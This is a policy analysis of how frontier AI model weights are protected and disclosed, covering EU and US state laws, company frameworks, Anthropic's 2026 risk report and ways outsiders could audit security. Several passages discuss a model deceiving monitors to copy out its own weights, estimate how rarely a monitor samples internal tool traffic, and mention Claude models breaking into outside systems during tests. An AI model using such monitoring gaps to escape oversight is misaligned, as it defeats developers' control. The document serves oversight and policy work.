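The last row can be justified because a European regulator has a weaker claim over a model that no European uses, and because reporting every experiment would burden researchers for little benefit. But the risk of theft doesn't depend on whether a model is for sale. If someone stole the research model's weights and posted them online, Europeans would be as exposed as anyone else, and the AI Office might never have heard of the model.

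The harder disputes will probably concern the fourth row. If engineers in California use an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the company could argue that the model was convenient but not essential, because people could have written the code. The Commission could answer that the service would not exist in its present form without the model. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel any fine, so the Commission's reading would hold only if the judges agreed.

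## What do American laws and authorities ask for now?

A developer that keeps its best model to itself may fall outside the EU's AI Act, but three American states regulate developers from the start of a large enough training run. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315. All three require the biggest developers to describe publicly how they protect their weights, but none requires a developer to report an ordinary theft of weights that hasn't hurt anyone.

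The laws are very similar because the later ones borrow heavily from California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, with compulsory independent audits added.

### Who has to comply

The laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the federal draft of 2024. Operations used to improve the model later also count, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would cross the threshold. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed it today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

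Only "large" frontier developers have to publish anything about weight security. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how valuable a developer's weights would be to a thief. A well-funded laboratory that trained a leading model but sold nothing would not have to describe its security, even if its weights were as valuable as Anthropic's.

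The duties apply only to a model's developer, meaning whoever trains it. AWS doesn't become a developer by storing another company's weights, so if a thief stole them from AWS, only the company that trained the model could owe the state a report.

Crowell thinks the laws reach any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which is "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". Their reach is less certain for models used only inside the company. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in Texas.

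| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the published framework and audits |
| Who must describe weight security | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must describe | Cybersecurity practices for "unreleased model weights" | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
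| Who reads it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; an auditor sees the full text |
| Thefts they must report | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline and recipient | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
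| Statement of who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### What developers must publish

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document about how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. New York and Illinois use the same words.

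The word "unreleased" could describe either the model or its weights. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) takes it to mean the weights of models that a company hasn't launched yet, so a developer wouldn't have to describe how it protects the models it already sells. But if the word describes the weights, it also covers closed models that customers already use, because their weights haven't been released.

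The laws don't define "release", and the rest of their text leaves its meaning unclear. They use "deploy" for making a model available to others, which suggests that releasing weights is something different. But they also require developers to state "the release date of the frontier model" when they launch one, which supports Infobae's reading. The broader reading makes more sense as policy, because a thief can do just as much with a commercial model's weights after the launch as before. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a company is likely to use many of the same measures to protect weights before and after launch.

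Even on the broader reading, the requirement covers less than the federal order of 2023. It mentions only cybersecurity practices, so a developer could leave out its guards and locked doors. It doesn't require a list of copies, hosts or people with access. Unlike the European Code, it doesn't require the developer to name the attackers it expects to stop. The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards. A careful developer might respond by giving a security level, but a few general references could also satisfy this part.

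The laws also require a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, which partly turns a duty to describe security into a duty to provide it. Suppose one company promises that two employees will approve every new copy of its weights, and another promises only "appropriate access controls". If a single engineer at each company copies the weights to another server without asking anyone, the first company has broken the law, but the second can argue that its controls were still appropriate.

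Companies therefore have a reason to promise little and to be vague about it. New York partly addresses this by requiring them to describe their practices "in detail", because the state can seek a penalty for a framework that doesn't meet the Act's requirements. The state could argue that a sentence about appropriate controls isn't detailed enough. The same sentence would be easier to defend in California.

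A company is also free to make its framework less strict. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A large developer also mustn't mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A false or misleading statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A company would have trouble using this defence if it claimed to encrypt every copy of its weights after its engineers had told it that 40 checkpoints were unencrypted.

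Before publishing, a company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. None of the laws routinely requires the company to send the full text to the state, though New York's regulator could require it to send its framework.

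Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks. The auditor may read unredacted documents and can therefore compare the company's promises about weights with its practices. The state gets a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so it may learn less about the company's security than the auditor does.

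Large developers also send the states confidential summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The frameworks must cover the risk of a model evading oversight, so a summary might discuss whether an internal model could copy out its own weights. It probably wouldn't discuss theft by a foreign spy, because that wouldn't result from the company's use of the model.

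### A theft that hurts nobody

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes to them, and exfiltration, but only if death or bodily injury results.

In the European example, a thief copies a developer's weights on 2 June and the developer notices on 20 June. Suppose this happens in 2027 and the developer is subject to all three state laws as well as the Code. It must send the AI Office a first report by 25 June, but it does not have to tell the states. The thief then uses the model in an attack that injures someone, and the developer finds out on 5 September. It now has until 8 September, about three months after the theft, to tell New York and Illinois, and until 20 September to tell California.

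The September reports also depend on the developer connecting the injury to its stolen model. The stolen copy runs on someone else's machines, where the developer can't see what the thief does with it, so it may never make the connection. The wording of the laws therefore suits an accident in a company's own service better than a theft.

The laws' emergency reporting rule has the same flaw. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights doesn't normally count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule wouldn't yet apply to a developer that had just watched a terrorist group copy a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. Most companies would surely call the FBI anyway, but the law should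 not depend on them doing so voluntarily.

Other parts of the definition would cover a few thefts in which nobody was injured. They include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can arise from how a developer stores a model. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report it.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model tricked the company's monitoring and copied out its own weights, the incident might therefore qualify as soon as it happened. The company would not have to report a human spy who stole the weights the same way until somebody was hurt.

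The New York State Senate's first version of the bill had a better test. It counted the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer would have had to report the incident within 72 hours to the Attorney General and a state security agency, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The June theft would probably have qualified if the model was dangerous.

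Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's. Under the new definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. New York kept the short reporting deadline, but it will now apply to far fewer reports.

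The injury test removes the most useful reports, those that arrive while officials can still warn likely targets or help look for the thief. A narrow definition does reduce trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and a state office that received a report each time might miss the serious ones. But the original bill already excluded trivial cases by requiring evidence of increased risk. A common definition also makes it easier for companies to comply in several states, though California could have achieved this by adopting New York's.

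New York may be able to make developers report thefts even without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's regulator make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after an incident and copies of companies' frameworks. Notice of thefts isn't among them, but the list is explicitly incomplete. A developer could object that the legislature had considered such a duty and dropped it, and a court might agree.

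The states could also learn of a theft from someone other than the company. SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer with good reason to believe that a stolen model posed such a danger could report it, even though the employer had no duty to. The RAISE Act has no similar protection. In all three states, anyone, including an engineer at a cloud host, may report a suspected critical safety incident.

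SB 53's section on employees has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. But this definition only helps determine which employees the section protects, and doesn't add to what the company must report. It is also unclear whether copying weights causes a "loss" when the owner still has the original, and SB 53 specifically excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares.

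### Who owns the developer

New York and Illinois also ask for ownership information. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, Infobae reports.

According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of at least 50%. An investor with 8% of a private developer would therefore be listed, but could be left off the next statement if the company went public.

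The company must renew its statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and in both states whenever the frontier model changes owners. This is the closest any of the laws comes to the 2023 order's question about who owns the weights. But the statement has to name the company's owners but not the model's owner, so a renewed statement might not reveal who bought the model. Both states' agencies are allowed to require further information, so they could fix this by adding a line to their forms.

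Possession isn't covered. If the invented developer gave Host B another 500 copies of its model, the developer would have no reason to update its statement, because neither the model nor the company would have a new owner.

### What a violation costs

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The other two states can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original bill set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

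These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $3 million about every 79. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is hundreds of times higher. A developer that broke several rules could face several penalties, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit might hurt it more than the penalty. But a company that cared only about money could find it cheaper to hide a reportable theft than to lose one large customer by reporting it.

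In New York and Illinois, the penalty for missing or false ownership information is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but all three laws reserve the main civil penalties for large developers.

New York seems to be preparing most actively to use its law. Its regulator, DIGIT, is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and the large developers share its running costs. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT can judge whether a framework is detailed enough by reading it, but it would need evidence from inside the company to check whether the company follows it.

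### What Washington asks for

The federal government has relied more on cooperation with frontier developers. Crowell describes a Trump administration order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training computation brings a model under it. This is apparently the June 2026 order on early access to models. Officials can use that access to test what a model can do, but not to find out who else has a copy of the weights. They could ask the developer about this at the same time, and a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might answer.

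The accord the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary too. A company that neglected the security of its model weights would face no legal penalty under it.

According to IAPP, a White House order also sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the three laws remain binding unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them. But losing broadband money could persuade a state legislature to weaken its law.

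Each of these states lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state has found the federal one at least roughly as strict. New York would still ask for copies of the reports, and Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits. If the federal government adopted a standard that covered thefts that cause no injuries, a developer that chose to follow it would have to report more than any of these states now requires.

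SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. For example, if a defence contract forbade a developer to describe how it protected the copy of a model on a classified network, the developer could leave that copy out of its published framework.

Export controls are a firmer federal tool because a company needs permission to send a controlled item abroad. In 2026 the government applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted them after the company "added more safeguards", according to a video caption in Zimmermann (2026), *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, published on 17 July.

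The caption doesn't explain what the safeguards were. They could have been filters that stop customers from misusing the models, or stronger protection for the weights. Filters would be a reasonable condition for letting foreign customers use a model over the internet, but they wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the weights. The difference matters especially for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they share the same weights. The episode shows that the government can use its control over exports to obtain changes from a developer, but not that it obtained better weight security.

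On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic US representative from California, wrote to five companies to ask about attempts to steal their weights and about their defences. His first question covers information that the state laws leave out, because a full answer would have to include thefts and failed attempts that had hurt nobody.

A congressional committee can compel an answer by subpoena, but a letter from a single representative has no legal force. The companies may ignore Khanna, reply in generalities, or brief him in private. Neither they nor he has to publish what they tell him. Refusing to answer would be awkward for a company that had called for more transparency, but the company with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to accept that embarrassment.

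## What do companies disclose, and can outsiders check it?

Developers had promised to describe their weight security before any state required it. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The state laws may have taken the word "unreleased" from there. The companies also agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. This fits the broader reading of "unreleased", because a company's commercial models are also its core property.

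In autumn 2023, before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings. One was security, including the protection of model weights. Each company decided how much detail to give.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they implemented them. The promise let them withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they would share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

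The exception is reasonable, but the company that benefits from it also decides when it applies. Anthropic (2025) gave almost the same two grounds for redacting parts of a pilot risk report. A reader of the public version can't tell whether the redacted text would be useful to a thief or embarrassing to Anthropic. However, Anthropic showed all of that text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This takes a company little effort and makes the exception much harder to abuse.

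The G7's Hiroshima Process added a standard questionnaire, which the OECD has run since 2025. Companies answer questions about their risk management, including security, and the OECD publishes the answers. Identical questions make the companies easier to compare, but the answers are still self-reported.

### Naming the attacker

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The most useful detail about weight security in a framework is the kind of attacker the company expects to stop, and the big developers differ a lot on this.

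Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's published security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are the levels Google thinks a model should have once it becomes dangerous enough, so readers can't tell from them what level Google has reached.

xAI's 2025 framework claims enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state. That is a clear claim, though xAI lists few measures that would support it. Meta's 2025 framework limits access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts and promises protection against theft as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition would let Meta skip a measure because it cost too much. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a longer list of measures, including independent security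 audits, but doesn't tie them to a particular class of attacker.

The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed the Seoul promises, but none of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese company. Some Chinese developers have less to describe because they release their weights publicly. Anyone may download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Moonshot can't protect them from theft, but it could explain how it guards its next model before release.

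### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic seems to publish more about weight security than other frontier AI companies, and it keeps old versions of its policy online, so outsiders can see what it has promised over time.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control that it planned for its more dangerous models, and the list is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would first have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding and kept them general to avoid compromising its defences.

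These plans became a package called ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the package aims to prevent both catastrophic misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 doesn't cover. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign power. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Suppose an engineer who is in debt and has access to the weights sells them to a criminal gang. The old wording arguably committed Anthropic to guarding against her, but the new wording excludes her if she counts as sophisticated.

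Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It affects a large part of the threat, because an engineer who already has access needs much less skill to steal weights than an outside hacker. Anthropic may still have made the change honestly, if it had realised that it couldn't keep the earlier promise. Outsiders can debate this only because Anthropic published both versions and the date. Stelling and colleagues found that some other commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat without a log of changes.

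When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its limits on outgoing data and its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Fifteen months later it listed limits on outgoing data among its controls, but sophisticated insiders were still out of scope.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. In the appendix on weight security, Anthropic says its protections should stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to a security writer's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the appendix excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as state hackers who chain together flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

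Anthropic's account of its own weakness is good evidence, because the company gains nothing by exaggerating that weakness. Its claim about the rest of the industry is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect its rivals' systems and the claim makes Anthropic's own gap look normal.

The appendix lists ten controls. Readers can judge them against the seven measures that RAND (2024) told developers to prioritize in the press release for its report on model weights. RAND said then that companies had not widely adopted any of the seven but could put all of them in place within a year.

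| RAND's priorities, 2024 | Closest controls in Anthropic's list, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies on a few monitored systems | Restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store weights; central monitoring for unusual activity |
| Let fewer people have access | Two people must approve access, but Anthropic gives no headcount |
| Harden interfaces against exfiltration | Limits on outgoing data |
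| Hire outside teams to attack the system | None listed |
| Build several layers of defence | Separate network zones; approved software only; hardware keys; approved devices only; hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of sensitive commands from unapproved locations |
| Run an insider-threat programme | None listed |
| Use confidential computing | None listed |

An empty row doesn't prove that Anthropic lacks the measure. Its 2024 plan included outside attack teams and an insider-threat programme, and it may have both. Confidential computing appears in neither list. The missing headcount matters because a two-person rule protects the weights less well if 2,000 employees can approve each other's requests than if 20 can.

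Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. If every control is equally likely to have a caveat, the chance that two particular controls, such as the limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule, both have none is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%. Some of the caveats may be trivial, but a reader can assume only that Anthropic applies each control to some extent, not that it applies any particular one everywhere.

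Anthropic explained why it redacted details of weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. It said there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and that it omitted them to keep them out of search engines and training data. The concern about training data is new to this subject. A human thief would have to find the passage, but a future model might learn it in training and could then use it against the company that trained it.

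Anthropic expects protecting its weights to become harder. One reason is that models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Another is that Anthropic is checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder, which gives people who want its models' abilities more reason to steal the weights. If Anthropic is right about this, a company that announces progress against distillation should also be spending more on guarding its weights.

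The monitoring figures are among the most useful in the report because they let outsiders roughly estimate the chance that a monitor would check any part of a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. A promise of "continuous monitoring" would not allow this. One monitor, which reads both what a model was asked and what it did, checks 25% of the consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an escape attempt took 100 exchanges of the second kind, and the monitor picked exchanges at random, it would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of checking at least one of them, and would still have to recognise it as part of an escape attempt. Other monitors and the limits on outgoing data might also stop the attempt.

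In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had admitted, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. He was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's systems. His assumption about omissions is difficult for any reader to check. A report with many embarrassing admissions is more believable than one with none, but a company could still admit to moderate problems and hide a worse one.

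### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, compared the twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that an imaginary company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This is a good answer to a developer who says more specific promises are impractical, because somebody in the industry has already made each promise counted in that score.

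The median score for "risk treatment" was 21%, and the imaginary company again got 54%. This category covers protection against theft but also safeguards against misuse, such as filters on a model's answers, so a company's score is a poor guide to how well it guards its weights.

The scores also measure only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with strong security would score badly if its framework were short, and one with weak security could quickly raise its score by promising more, though in California breaking those promises would be illegal.

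Two of their findings are more informative about security than the totals. Many companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" where an outsider would want to know what they will do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, whose job is to check whether a company follows its own rules. If no one inside a company checks whether its two-person rule is followed, its framework's description of the rule may be wrong even if nobody lied.

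The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues. Neither of its 2025 editions gave any company an overall grade above C+. None of the six domains is specifically about weight security, and the graders, like SaferAI's, rely mostly on what companies publish or choose to tell them.

### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's security level 3, citing two unnamed people. This was a judgement of the companies' actual security, which ratings of documents can't provide. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to Daily Sabah.

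One named source, Brianna Rosen, gave a similar assessment, telling the paper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' security practices. She is research director at the think tank IAPS, according to newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the story. Anne Neuberger, whom Gupta also quotes, gave no rating.

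These may not be three independent opinions, because the unnamed sources could have been describing the same assessments Rosen had seen, or even her own work. The coverage also leaves out who made the assessments and whether the assessors graded the measures in place or the attacker those measures would stop, either of which RAND's scale allows.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The summary at the top of Mehta's article places both companies below level 3, but she writes "at or below" in the text. Some readers may also have thought the story reported a theft. As newmoney points out, it was about how well the companies could resist an attack, and nobody had found that one had succeeded.

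Anthropic's rating is believable even without the unnamed sources, because the company's own account would put it just below SL3. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, and Anthropic doesn't claim to protect against the insiders best placed to steal weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't specify an attacker, so the same comparison isn't possible and the rating depends more on the newspaper's sources.

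If the rating is right, progress has been slow. RAND's seven priorities overlap heavily with SL3, and RAND thought companies could carry them out within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the best-funded developers had apparently not finished them.

### The break-in OpenAI kept to itself

The public sometimes learns about a company's security only because an insider talks. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

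OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not taken any customers' or partners' data. They did not inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hack became public about 15 months after the staff were told.

No weights were involved, so most duties to report a theft of weights would not have applied even if they had existed. OpenAI's decision is still relevant because it depended on who the hacker was, and OpenAI judged that by itself. The FBI and the intelligence agencies are better than an AI company at recognising a foreign spy who is pretending to be a lone hacker, but they had no chance to investigate. OpenAI may well have been right about him, but nobody outside the company could say how it had reached its conclusion.

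### Checking a single claim

Whether outsiders can verify a company's security depends on the claim and how they check it. Anthropic, for example, claims that two people must approve access to its model weights.

An outside reviewer could start by reading the unredacted policy, checking whether this control is one of the six with a caveat, and asking whether the rule applies to administrators and to cloud providers' staff. Reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had seen material that Anthropic didn't publish, and it concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. That review didn't cover weight security, but a review of weight security would use the same method.

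A document review can't reveal weaknesses that no one has written down. If engineers have an old script that bypasses the approval system, the written policy will still look sound. The reviewer also depends on the company's willingness to share documents, unless a law such as the EU's AI Act requires it to.

Legislators' questions have the same weakness, but more severely. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones and which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. The question about internal systems concerns weight security, even though the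 test incidents prompted it.

An on-site auditor can compare the policy with what people do. She might pick 100 random occasions when someone read the weights and check whether each had the required second approval. If 2% of all reads lack it, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one case. If only 0.1% lack it, her chance falls to about 10%, even though a thief needs only one such read.

An auditor who samples logs can find only what the logs record. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An auditor who asked for the list of flagged exchanges would have received an empty list,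 just as if there had been nothing to flag. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The remedy is to compare records that different people keep. Suppose a cloud host's storage system counts 1,000 reads of the weights in a month, while the developer's approval system shows 990 approvals. The auditor can then ask about the ten extra reads, and an engineer who wanted to hide them would have had to alter both companies' records.

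### Trying to break in

Testers can find weaknesses that neither the policy nor the logs reveal by attacking the system. If a policy requires two people to approve access, for example, a tester tries to get access with only one approval. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the August report.

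A test in which the attackers fail to get in is much weaker evidence. If an outside team had a 45% chance of stealing the weights on each attempt, it would still fail five separate attempts in a row about 5% of the time. Five failures therefore can't rule out that a team of that quality would succeed in nearly half of its attempts. They show even less about how well the weights are protected against a state with more staff, more time and knowledge of flaws it has kept secret for years.

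A good report on such a test would therefore give the team's budget, time limit and starting access, and the methods the company forbade. Without these details, "experts tried and failed" could describe an elite team with six months and an employee's login, or two consultants with a week and no permission to phone staff.

### Asking the chip

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check part of a company's security claim without trusting its employees. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash with that key. An outsider checks the signature against the maker's published key and compares the hash with the hash of the approved software.

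If the approved software refuses to release the weights without two signatures, the outsider has good evidence that this machine enforces the two-person rule, and doesn't have to visit the data centre or see the weights to get it. The check can also run every hour, whereas an auditor may come once a year.

Attestation works only for machines that the auditor knows about. An unlisted research server sends no signed message, so 5,000 machines could all attest correctly while a stolen or forgotten copy sits on another. The auditor must also trust the chip maker and whoever approved the software. Commercial designs don't yet protect chips from physical attack, so someone who can open the machine may be able to bypass attestation. Attestation would be most useful together with an inventory like the invented one, because the auditor could then ask about every listed copy whose machine hadn't reported.

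### People on the inside

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company for months, with access to its systems. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called for this kind of access, though his concern was what the models can do and how well the safety measures work, not weight theft in particular. A company can prepare for an annual audit, but it is hard to hide everyday practices from someone who works there for months. An evaluator could see, for example, whether staff skip the second approval when a launch is late and the approver has gone home.

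The same closeness can make evaluators less critical, because they come to like their colleagues or hope for a job at the company. Giving evaluators access to the weights also increases the risk of theft, since a spy could bribe them to copy the model. For most purposes they don't need that access and can examine approvals, logs and test results instead.

Employees know more than any evaluator could learn. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules. It gives staff more ways to report, protects them from retaliation, and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter a lot, because an engineer who notices that a colleague has approved 200 requests in an hour may not be sure that it is wrong and might not want to make a formal accusation.

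Internal reporting channels work only if the people who receive the reports want to hear about problems. According to the New York Times, a researcher at OpenAI told its board after the 2023 break-in that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He later lost his job. OpenAI said that his security concerns were not the reason, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. Either way, his departure may discourage other employees from raising concerns.

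A report from an employee also needs checking, because most employees see only their part of the system. Someone who finds an unprotected checkpoint, for example, may not know that the network around it is isolated. Whistleblowers are most useful for telling an auditor where to look.

### Who could do the checking?

The organisations that know frontier models best may not be experts in protecting their weights. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and METR among the independent bodies that have tested its models. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether a guard can be bribed or a supplier's chip has a hidden flaw. The skills do overlap to some extent, as METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring shows.

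Commercial security firms know about guards and suppliers, and many employ former intelligence officers. But the developer usually chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Intelligence agencies know the most about state attackers and don't need the developer's money. But they may have their own uses for what they find, including a model's weaknesses, and they rarely publish their conclusions.

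Independence also requires that someone other than management can start a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This is better than letting management choose its own reviewers. The policy also has separate provisions on how reviewers are selected, what they can access and what the review should cover. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report and should request one next time.

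A team assessing weight security should probably include both specialists who break into networks and buildings and people who understand how researchers use the weights. Someone other than the company's management should choose the team, and the contract should guarantee the team's right to publish its conclusion. That conclusion could be very short, giving the date, the copies examined, the kind of attacker considered, the security level of the worst-protected copy, and anything the company refused to show. The people who assessed Anthropic and OpenAI before the Financial Times wrote about them presumably knew most of these details, but the public got only a single number from two people it can't question.

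## What can governments do with the information?

A report on weight security is worth producing only if officials can use it. In 2024 the Commerce Department mostly discussed defence supply, but supporters of such reports suggest other uses, such as warning a company about spies or estimating how much a rival country would gain from a theft. Some of these uses need only a small part of a full report, while others need information that no description of security would provide.

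### Warning a developer

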